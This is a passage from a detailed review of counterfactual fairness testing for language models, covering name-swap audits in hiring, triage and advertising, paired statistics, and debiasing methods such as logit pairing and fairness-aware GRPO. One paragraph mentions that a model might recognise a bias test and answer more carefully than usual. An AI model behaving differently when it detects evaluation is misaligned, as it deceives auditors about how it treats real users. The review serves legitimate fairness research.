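A good model needs high scores on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that always picks one of the two groups, and picks correctly whenever one of them is correct, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 on CtxtAware.

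GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two popular earlier tests but rarely above 0.75 on these newer tests. Instructing models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case. When Wang and colleagues instead encouraged models to notice differences, DiffAware scores could rise, but CtxtAware scores fell.

The same trade-off appears in a newer model. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four value-based benchmarks on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose DiffAware scores ranged from 17% to 77%. Having the model first decide whether group membership was relevant, then answer, raised all four scores. But the model was distinguishing between groups more often without getting better at judging when it should. On the affirmative-action questions, DiffAware rose from 77% to 90%, while the paper's overall accuracy figures imply that correct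 answers on the equal-treatment questions fell from 44% to 14%.

People can dispute the "correct" answers to questions about values. Someone who opposes affirmative action on principle would score badly on that benchmark. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest that users choose benchmarks that fit their purpose and values. *DART* (2026), which trains a model to recognise relevant differences, notes that there is still no other large, independently sourced benchmark for this ability. An employer testing a résumé screener can avoid some of the dispute by deciding which pairs should receive equal scores before seeing the results.

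### Signed and absolute gaps

Suppose a model scores four résumés twice, once with a group A name and once with a group B name. The differences in score, A minus B, are +0.10, −0.10, +0.02 and −0.02. The signed average is 0, while the average absolute difference is 0.06.

The signed average shows whether the model favours one group overall, and here it favours neither. The absolute average shows how much the name matters to individual applicants, two of whom gain or lose ten points because of it. Reporting only the signed average would hide these changes in individual scores.

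The absolute average tends to be too large if the model gives different scores to the same text on different runs, as language models often do. Random differences tend to cancel in the signed average, but they can't cancel when every difference counts as positive. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that noise similarly inflates, on average, measures of how much a model's accuracy or error rates vary between groups. Their proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the average.

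A model that ignores names completely can still show a large gap if its scores vary between runs. If each résumé's score varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average absolute difference between two runs is about 0.056, almost the same as the 0.06 above. Testing more résumés would not reduce this difference, but averaging ten runs of each version would reduce it to about 0.018.

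A simple bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve the problem. Lum and colleagues found that resampling adds more noise, so the resulting intervals often miss the true value. They prefer to measure disparities with the variance, because noise inflates it by a known amount that the tester can subtract.

The same idea works for squared differences between paired texts. The four differences above have an average square of 0.0052. The noise just described would contribute 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 of that. Subtracting it leaves 0.0002, and the square root gives a typical real difference of about 0.014. Four résumés are far too few for a reliable estimate, but noise could explain nearly all of the apparent gap.

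Even if a classifier always gives the same text the same score, almost any change of wording may move that score a little. The tester should therefore compare between-group swaps with same-group swaps. For each résumé, the tester can subtract the absolute score change after a same-group swap from the absolute score change after a between-group swap, then check whether the average is above zero.

### Choosing a paired test

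For numerical scores, the usual choice is the paired t-test, which Seshadri and colleagues used for sentiment. It calculates

t = d̄/(s/√n),

where d̄ is the average signed difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. Suppose 100 résumés score 0.02 higher on average with group A names, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08. Then t is 0.02/0.008 = 2.5, and a result at least this extreme would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if names made no difference on average.

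A test that ignored the pairing would miss this. If scores vary between résumés with a standard deviation of 0.25, comparing the two sets of 100 scores as if they came from different people gives a t of only 0.57. Pairing removes the variation between résumés, which has nothing to do with the names. When a few very large differences dominate the average, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is safer because it uses the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes.

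McNemar's test suits yes-or-no decisions and uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. Suppose an employer tests 500 résumés and finds that 30 would get an interview only with the group A name and 15 only with the group B name. If names favoured neither group, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. A split of 23 to 22 would not be statistically significant, even though the name would still have decided the outcome for 9% of applicants. Like the t-test, McNemar's test detects an overall advantage for one group and can miss sensitivity that runs in both directions.

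All these tests assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs made from the same template or scenario are not. Wang and colleagues, for example, use legal questions from 66 scenarios with about 15 phrasings each, so they resample whole scenarios when estimating uncertainty. Likewise, two million sentences from one template give strong evidence about that template but little about other wordings.

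Long lists of terms also produce false alarms. The 50 identity terms in Garg and colleagues' full list form 1,225 pairs. If each pair were tested at the usual 5% level, about 61 would appear significant even if the model ignored identity. The tester should therefore use a stricter threshold or choose a few comparisons in advance.

### Equal outputs without equal error rates

Garg and colleagues point out that a model can pass a swap test but fail equalised odds, or the reverse. To illustrate this with the résumé screener, suppose all 240 qualified applicants in group A list a degree, all 40 qualified applicants in group B list an apprenticeship, and the unqualified applicants list neither.

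| Rule | Qualified selected, group A | Qualified selected, group B | Unqualified selected | Decisions changed by swapping names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select anyone with a degree | 240 of 240 | 0 of 40 | 0 | 0 of 500 |
| Select A names with a degree and B names with an apprenticeship | 240 of 240 | 40 of 40 | 0 | 280 of 500 |

The first rule passes the swap test but fails equalised odds, because it rejects every qualified person in group B. The second makes no mistakes, so it satisfies equalised odds, but every qualified applicant would lose the interview under a name from the other group. Outcome data can't reveal this problem, because no one in group A has an apprenticeship and no one in group B has a degree. The employer would discover it only when someone applied with the other group's qualification.

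### Comparing written answers

A language model's reply is often several paragraphs long, so the tester also needs a way to measure how much two replies differ. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAFFE, a framework that treats the comparison like an ordinary software test. For each test, it records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings, the two prompts and the minimum similarity between the replies needed to pass.

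CAFFE takes its topics from CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. GPT-4o mini reduced each pair to a topic, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The model then wrote new pairs of prompts for four purposes, such as asking a question or requesting a recommendation. Parziale and colleagues settled on twelve pairs per topic and purpose after measuring how much new vocabulary each additional prompt contributed.

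The researchers tried three measures of similarity on 10,858 pairs, requiring a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to pass. With the measure they chose, between 75% and 93% of tests failed, depending on the model. These figures are poor evidence of unfairness, because the researchers chose that measure for flagging the most failures. Another measure flagged at most about 6% for GPT-4o mini. They also report no comparison with replies to the same prompt asked twice, so ordinary random variation could explain many of the failures.

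Many of the pairs may be asymmetric too. In one pair, the first prompt asks how emotional sensitivity affects "the lived experiences of gay men", and the second asks the same about straight men. An accurate answer to the first might mention stigma that straight men do not face. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that different replies can both be appropriate, and they leave the final judgement to a human tester. CAFFE's record-keeping is useful because it makes a test repeatable, but its pass mark should be based on how similar the model's replies are when the same prompt is repeated.

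Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, build this comparison into their method, FiSCo. They collect several replies for each group, split each reply into separate claims, and compare the replies in pairs, calculating the share of claims in each reply that the other supports. They then use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, to check whether replies for different groups are less similar than replies for the same group. The test flagged between 5% and 37% of prompts across nine models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. The lowest figure, for gender in Claude 3 Sonnet, is the rate expected by chance from a test at the 5% level.

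FiSCo probably still flags too many prompts. With ten replies per group, it compares 100 between-group similarities with 90 within-group similarities, but all 190 come from the same 20 replies. Welch's test treats the similarities as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A safer method is to shuffle the group labels among the 20 replies many times, recalculate the difference each time, and see how often it is at least as large as the observed difference.

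## Auditing large language models with swapped names and profiles

Since 2023, researchers have used paired tests to audit language models on hiring, lending, emergency care, career advice and advertising. They have repeatedly found that changing only a person's name or description can change a model's answer. But the favoured group differs between audits, sometimes when the model is nominally the same.

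### Three early audits

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on yes-or-no decisions in 70 scenarios, such as approving a loan or making a job offer. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Combining the scenarios with nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts, each stating the person's age, race and gender outright.

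Their score is a person's log-odds of a "yes", log(p/(1 − p)), minus those of a 60-year-old White man. If he had a 50% chance of a "yes", someone with a score of 1 would have a 73% chance. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60. When only a name indicated race and gender, the advantages were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore demographic details, cut the average score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to only 54%.

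Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found the opposite pattern in three embedding models based on Mistral-7B. They added names to 554 résumés and compared the embeddings with those of 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They treated the 10% of résumés most similar to each description as selected. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%, and White men's names had an advantage over Black men's in every test. These percentages don't measure how large the advantages were, only how often they were significant.

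In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, covering four racial groups and two genders. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral read the résumé and interview transcript, then rated the applicant from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White applicants, though Mistral's models showed smaller differences.

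Gaebler and colleagues also checked whether the pattern was specific to their setup. With GPT-3.5, it persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

### Why the early audits disagree

Changing the names reversed Wilson and Caliskan's result for race. In their main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the difference in population. When they used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The original names are closer to what an employer would receive, but the equally common names better separate the effect of race from that of a name's familiarity.

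The kind of model may matter too, because chatbots go through further training that rewards answers people approve of. Tamkin and colleagues speculate that Claude may have overgeneralised from examples meant to counter racism and sexism, or that the people rating its answers had different preferences from the average voter. Testing these explanations would require comparing the same model before and after this further training.

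The tasks also differed. Gaebler and colleagues' models rated each applicant separately, so everyone could score well. In a ranking, one résumé can enter the top 10% only if another drops out, and a tiny difference in similarity can decide which one is included. A ranking can therefore turn a slight preference into a large difference in who gets selected.

### Fourteen models on one hiring test

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) avoided many of these differences by giving 14 models the same task. For each of about 6,000 real American job postings, they invented four pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a phone interview. For 13 of the models, they also compared 48,048 pairs of men and women.

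The table shows five of the models. A positive figure means that the model favoured White or male names, in percentage points.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

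GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names or men. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest in favour of women, at 5.80 points. For comparison, a field experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, probably because developers changed their post-training methods. But only one of their models dates from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, perhaps in a different version, favoured women and minority applicants, and Tamkin and colleagues found the same preference in Claude 2.0 using their own scenarios. Differences between the tasks therefore probably explain part of the apparent reversal.

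The results for the newer models are more convincing because the same large test covered models from eight companies, and none showed a significant advantage for White names. However, the newest model tested dates from April 2026, and none is a current flagship. Abdullah X tested several later models using Chilean surnames and also found little effect on decisions.

### Urgency ratings for men and women

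In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether five models would give a patient the same urgency rating whether the patient was described as a man or a woman. They turned records from a Boston emergency department into short descriptions with an invented first name and the patient's age, gender, symptoms, vital signs and medication. The two descriptions in each of 9,346 pairs differed only in name and gender. The models rated each description from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

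In a separate run, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions. The last column shows how often the ratings still differed.

| Model | Ratings differed | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Ratings differed, identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
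| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews treat any rate above 5% as evidence that a model is sensitive to gender. But removing the name, age and gender should have made the two texts in each pair identical, and three of the models still rated the two texts differently about as often as when only identity differed, or more often. Random variation between runs could explain nearly all of the differences for Mistral Small and Nemotron. Young and Matthews measured this variation directly only for Gemini, where repeating the same text changed 0.4% of ratings.

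The direction of the changes is better evidence, since random variation should lower men's and women's urgency ratings equally often. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent more than twice as often as the man, but this imbalance disappeared without the identity details. Changing only the gender words still produced an imbalance of 1.57 to 1. Replacing a name with another of the same gender and race changed 9.9% of ratings, but raised and lowered them about equally often. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

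Telling the models to ignore demographics did not reliably help. DeepSeek's imbalance hardly changed, while the share of differing ratings rose to 34.3% for Mistral Small and 38.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano. Young and Matthews interpret the increases as greater sensitivity to gender, but the instruction may simply have made the ratings less stable. The written descriptions also leave out much of what a triage nurse would see, such as how ill the patient looks, so the results don't show how a hospital's triage would change.

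### Career advice and advertising

Some audits vary the identity of the user asking the question. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. The user described themselves as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant, which made eight profiles. Neither model refused any of the requests.

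The tone of the advice varied somewhat. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger US-born men than with older US-born women. The difference was half a standard deviation, or less than one extra hedging word per reply. Llama's advice was 0.39 standard deviations less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men.

This is weak evidence of unequal treatment. Comparing every pair of identities on hedging and positivity in both models takes 112 tests, and about six would look significant by chance. The lists of the largest differences contain three significant results. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests and call their findings exploratory. They also collected only one reply per prompt and identity, so they couldn't measure how much the tone varies when the prompt and identity stay the same.

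Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, studied models that judge whether an advertisement fits a search. The researchers work at Microsoft and tested GPT-4o and a version of Qwen-7B that they had trained on 700,000 examples. They kept the advertisement the same and changed the group named in an invented search, such as jobs for men or for women. Qwen gave these relevance scores:

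| Group named in the search | Engineering jobs | Nursing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| "Males" | 0.867 | 0.246 |
| "Females" | 0.270 | 0.871 |
| "Women" | 0.369 | 0.862 |

Including "women" makes the result more convincing, because replacing "females" with "women" changed the engineering score by 0.10, while replacing it with "males" changed it by 0.60. The age results failed the same check. The engineering score was 0.373 for "young adults" but 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35", so wording could account for any difference between age groups.

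GPT-4o also favoured men for engineering and women for nursing, but Wang and colleagues report only selected cases for it and altered the counts for confidentiality. For engineering jobs, Qwen scored searches naming Black people lower than those naming White people, while GPT-4o rated those naming Black people more favourably.

Wang and colleagues also translated real searches and advertisements. To allow for random variation, they ran the English text twice and measured how often GPT-4o gave the same label. Agreement with the first English run was 11 points lower for Chinese and 13 points lower for Finnish than for the repeated English text. The urgency test needed a repeat run like this for every model.

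### What can make an audit misleading

A model's forced choices may not predict its longer answers. Gao and colleagues' models could answer with only one word, whereas an employer might ask for a salary estimate or a written recommendation. Keita and colleagues asked each model for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. The male versions received higher salary estimates but only slightly more management jobs. The recommendations used warmer words for the female versions and more words suggesting initiative for the male ones, though this largely repeated the gendered adjectives in the résumés. Someone who looked only at the job lists could have concluded that the models treated men and women almost equally.

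Keita and colleagues review an earlier study that supports the same conclusion. Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) found the most pronounced bias in salary negotiation advice and negligible bias in answers to benchmark questions.

The role in the prompt can also change the result. Keita and colleagues repeated their salary test on 300 résumés with the same adjectives in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Rewording had less effect in Tamkin and colleagues' audit, where emotional language widened the gaps and a formal list of facts narrowed them, but neither reversed them.

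An audit can miss a gap if it gives the model too little context. Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title, company, location and date with a short profile, which is much less than a real recruiter would have. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic company details widened some gaps considerably. The wording of the job advertisement can also affect scores. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, six models gave Black job seekers the lowest scores, about 6.8 out of 10, when the advertisement used subtly exclusionary language. Scores for men and women within each racial group differed by at most 0.16 points.

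An audit may also fail to convey the identity it is meant to test. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to identify each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. When Keita and colleagues ran a similar check, four models recognised at least 98.5% of the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions, but only 8% of the White ones, for which they mostly answered that race was unclear. Comparing the Black and White versions was therefore close to comparing Black applicants with applicants of unspecified race.

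Including a résumé without a name can reveal a problem that comparing only named groups could miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model rated an underqualified candidate lower with Black, Hispanic and White names alike than with no name.

If a model outputs "yes" for nearly everyone, the rates of "yes" have little room to differ between groups. Tamkin and colleagues used log-odds partly for this reason. An auditor can also use borderline cases, where a name is more likely to change the decision.

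A model might recognise that it is taking a bias test and answer more carefully than usual. Prompts that state someone's race for no apparent reason, or begin "I am a younger male immigrant professional", could easily reveal the test. Putting the demographic cue in an otherwise ordinary document makes the model less likely to recognise it. If the model writes out its reasoning, an auditor can look for comments about being tested, though their absence would not prove that the model did not notice.

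Auditors also need a way to score long replies. Counting hedging words is consistent but crude. A second language model can judge whether advice is helpful or condescending, but it may have the same bias as the model under test. For example, it might rate identical advice as more suitable for a man. Auditors can remove names from the replies before the second model rates them, and can test whether its ratings change when identical replies contain different names. People should also rate a sample, because neither step would show whether the second model's standards are sensible.

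### What a small average gap shows

In the earlier example of 500 résumés where the changed decisions split 23 to 22, the average gap is 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.4 to 2.8. A test of that size can't rule out a gap as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. With 24,024 pairs, Gao and colleagues could measure that model's gap to within about 0.3 points. To call a gap negligible, the auditor should decide in advance how large a gap would matter and show that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions.

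A gap of a few percentage points is a larger relative difference when few people are selected. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, but callbacks were rare, so the gap was only about 3.2 points. The impact ratio was about 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. If half of the applicants with White-sounding names had received a callback, the same 3.2-point gap would have given a ratio of 0.94.

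An average can also hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by only 3 points overall, yet its decision differed between the two names in 15% of pairs. Opposite gaps in different groups can also cancel out. GPT-4.1 Nano's urgency ratings were nearly balanced overall, but among patients aged 65 and over, it rated the woman less urgent 1.68 times as often as the man. Among those aged 18 to 44, the ratio was 0.80.

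A precisely estimated difference near zero supports only the claim that, on average, this version of the model treated these names alike with this prompt and these cases. To make that claim about a deployed system, the auditor has to test the whole system, including its instructions, the documents it reads and its cut-off for selection. A change to any of these could change the result, so the auditor would need to repeat the test.

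Even a name-swap test that finds no gap does not show that real applicants from different groups fare equally well. A system that deletes names before passing the résumé to the model would show no gap. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, the ratios between groups' selection rates changed relatively little, and a classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. Those ratios might reflect real differences in qualifications, bias triggered by the remaining clues, or both, and an auditor can't determine which by swapping names.

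## Training a model to answer both versions alike

When an audit finds that swapping a name or an identity term changes a model's output, the developer can use the same kind of swap in training. This is fairly simple for a classifier that outputs one number, but harder for a language model that writes long answers, because two equally good answers rarely use the same words.

### Three remedies for a toxicity classifier

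Garg and colleagues tried three ways of making a toxicity classifier ignore identity terms.

*Blindness* replaces every term on a list, such as "gay" or "Muslim", with the same special token. The classifier can detect that a comment mentions an identity but not which one, so swapping one listed term for another can't change the score. The score can still depend on unlisted words associated with a group, such as "church" or "temple". The classifier must also give the same score to both texts in an asymmetric pair, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight".

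*Counterfactual data augmentation* adds swapped copies of the training texts and gives them the original labels. The screening rule described earlier makes no mistakes on the real résumés, but it accepts degrees only under group A names and apprenticeships only under group B names. If the employer adds a copy of each résumé with a name from the other group, the rule wrongly rejects 280 qualified applicants among the copies. A rule that accepts anyone with a degree or an apprenticeship makes no mistakes on either set, so training now favours it.

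However, augmentation doesn't directly require the two versions to get equal scores. A classifier that gives a toxic comment a score of 0.99 and its swapped copy 0.60 has labelled both correctly, and the loss doesn't compare the two scores.

*Counterfactual logit pairing* adds that comparison. A logit, g(x), is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability, f(x). Training minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|,

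where J is the ordinary loss, x′ is a randomly swapped version of x, E is the average over such swaps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", the original classifier's scores of 98% and 2% correspond to logits of 3.89 and −3.89, so this pair adds 7.78λ to the loss. Logits also register differences near the ends of the scale. Probabilities of 98% and 99.9% differ by only 1.9 points, but their logits differ by 3.0. Unlike adversarial training, logit pairing needs no second network and no group labels, only a list of terms to swap.

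Garg and colleagues trained small neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 identity terms in training and held out 12 others, plus three two-word terms, for testing. The first two columns below give the average counterfactual gap on non-toxic comments from another forum. The last two give the average difference between identity groups in how often the classifier was right.

| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | Group difference, toxic comments | Group difference, non-toxic comments |
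|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 8.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 8.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 7.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 10.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 11.2 points | 4.1 points |

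Augmentation barely helped, and on artificial non-toxic sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the terms used in training but reduced it by about a sixth at most for held-out terms. A developer therefore can't assume that training on a short list of terms will protect groups missing from the list.

Blindness can create new gaps. It raised the score for "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.61, the same as for "gay", "Jewish" and "Muslim". "Christian" was a held-out term and scored only 0.16, so the difference between the "Jewish" and "Christian" sentences grew from 0.24 to 0.45. With λ = 5, logit pairing gave all five sentences a score of 0.13 or 0.14.

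Overall accuracy hardly changed, with every method's AUROC between 0.962 and 0.964 on the Wikipedia test set. But identity terms are less common there than in the forum comments, so losses on comments containing them could have little effect on this score. Among forum comments with identity terms, the methods that narrowed the gap were better at recognising harmless comments but worse at catching toxic ones.

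Some of those losses come from asymmetric pairs. With λ = 5, the classifier trained with logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the original caught, and caught 20 that the original missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the particular group they mentioned, which leaves 56 losses with some other cause.

Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because training had made the network's embeddings of the identity terms nearly the same. This small network could not ignore an identity term in one sentence and use it in another, though a larger model that represents each word in context might.

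### Writing better copies

Augmentation works only as well as the swaps it relies on. In English, exchanging words such as "he" and "she" can be enough. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) report in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* that Zhao and colleagues (2018) used this method to reduce gender stereotyping in coreference resolution without harming performance.

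Making "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) feminine in Spanish changes all three words, giving "la ingeniera experta". Zmigrod and colleagues' program first analyses the grammar of a sentence and changes the gender of one noun. A statistical model then scores how well the grammatical tags of each linked pair of words agree, which determines what else has to change, and the program generates the new word forms. It got about 90% of the forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. It handled phrases like "an engineer and a writer" poorly because it couldn't determine whether both nouns referred to the same person.

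The researchers added the rewritten sentences to Wikipedia text and trained language models on the result. They measured stereotyping by comparing the probabilities the models gave to masculine and feminine phrases, such as the two Spanish versions of "the good engineer". Stereotyping fell by a factor of 2.5 on average, with a low of 1.2 in Italian and a high of 5.0 in Spanish. After simple word swapping, the Spanish model gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

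Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, replaced rule-based rewriting with a trained model. They paid 524 people to rewrite 98,583 passages so that each referred to a different gender, race or age group, then trained a language model on the results. Given a passage, a word in it and a target group, the model changes that word and the related names and pronouns. Its output matched human rewrites more closely than that of two rule-based tools, one of which produced the ungrammatical phrase "him friends cheek".

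Fine-tuning RoBERTa on rewritten data reduced the share of predictions that changed when the rewriter altered the input, from 4.7% to 3.2% on average. The average score on the original tasks fell only from 84.3 to 83.9. Qian and colleagues also trained FairBERTa on rewritten text from the start. After the same fine-tuning, 3.2% of its predictions changed too, so training from the start on rewritten text, which takes much more compute, added almost nothing on this measure. FairBERTa's results on other bias tests were mixed.

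The same rewriter produced the training and test texts, so part of the improvement may come from the model's familiarity with the rewriter's style. The rewriter also introduces factual errors. It changed Queen Victoria to a King Victor, which might not matter for sentiment analysis but would be harmful in training data for detecting misinformation.

### How training for helpfulness widened the gaps

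Copying the original label works for a classifier, but an open-ended question to a chatbot has no single correct answer to copy. Developers often improve such answers with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward model has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers.

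Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that this kind of training made a model's answers more helpful but also made it treat groups less equally. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, here 16. Each answer's reward is then standardised:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

GRPO never compares answers to different prompts, so it doesn't encourage the model to treat a man and a woman alike when they ask the same question.

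The reward model made the bias worse. The researchers used it to score answers that contained no demographic words, each under two prompts that differed only in the group they named. The same answer scored 0.243 higher on average when the prompt described a White person rather than a Black person, and 0.236 higher for a man than for a woman.

A constant advantage for one prompt has no effect in GRPO, because it raises the reward for every answer to that prompt equally. But the White prompt's advantage varied, raising the reward by 0.331 for answers written for a White person and by only 0.153 for answers written for a Black person. Each answer therefore received a bonus of about 0.09 under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. Training with GRPO on this bonus can lead the model to tailor its answers to the group, even when the group has nothing to do with the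 question. Because the experiments used only one reward model, it's unclear how much of the widening this bonus caused.

### Four ways to connect the two answers

Demir and colleagues tested four additions to GRPO. Here, x and x′ are the two prompts in a pair, y and y′ are their answers, and r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. A simple program, τ, rewrites an answer for the other group, for example by changing "she" to "he".

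*Response matching* compares the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same answer so far, and penalises the average difference between them. The penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as using the right pronoun for each prompt.

*Reward symmetrisation* scores each answer under both prompts and averages the results:

½[r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))].

Averaging the rewards under both prompts lowers the score of an answer that does well only under its own prompt. But an answer with rewards of 10 and 2 still averages 6, so it ranks above one that scores 5 under both.

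*Reward expectation matching* pushes the average rewards for the two prompts, μ and μ′, together by minimising

½(μ − μ′)².

If one prompt's answers have a higher average reward, the method reduces the rewards of the better answers to that prompt and increases those of the better answers to the other. But the two averages may not be on the same scale, because a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the reward of every answer to one prompt would leave the model's training loss unchanged but change the difference between the averages, μ − μ′, by five.

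*Transformed reward expectation matching* removes this problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. Under the woman's prompt, it compares the answers written for her with the man's answers rewritten to refer to a woman. It then does the same in reverse under the man's prompt. Any constant the reward model adds for a prompt is added to both sets and cancels out.

The invented example below shows the difference. The reward model adds two points to every answer under the man's prompt.

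| | Woman's prompt: her answers, his rewritten | Man's prompt: his answers, hers rewritten | Gap between own-prompt averages | Gaps within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good answers | 5, 5 | 7, 7 | 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Better answers for the man | 5, 6 | 8, 7 | 3 | −1 and 1 |
| Answers tailored to each group | 6, 5 | 8, 7 | 2 | 1 and 1 |

Ordinary expectation matching measures a two-point gap even when the answers are equally good, and it can't distinguish that case from tailoring. The transformed version shows no gap when the answers are equally good, and it detects both kinds of unequal treatment. It still compares only average scores, so two sets of answers that differ in substance could pass if the reward model gave them the same average score.

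### What the Meta experiments found

The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model that had not learned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned people, to keep demographic bias low at the start. They then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, either alone or with one of the four additions.

The full dataset contains 2,582 pairs of prompts, each varying either race (Black or White) or gender (female or male). One language model built the pairs, and another labelled them using a policy developed with domain experts. The main experiments used only the 1,737 pairs in which the group should make no difference to the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions.

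Ordinary GRPO had the widest gap on Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no decisions, the lowest accuracy on Wang and colleagues' questions that require equal treatment, and the lowest scores for open answers. All the methods earned similar rewards on prompts that mentioned no group, so the four additions did little harm to general helpfulness.

Three language models graded the open answers. They judged whether the advice, the assumed ability and the tone would be the same for the other group, and whether the answer made unnecessary remarks about the person's identity. The judges agreed only weakly, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging over many answers reduces random noise, but not any bias the judges share. The judges also saw only one answer at a time, so they couldn't compare it with the model's answer for the other group.

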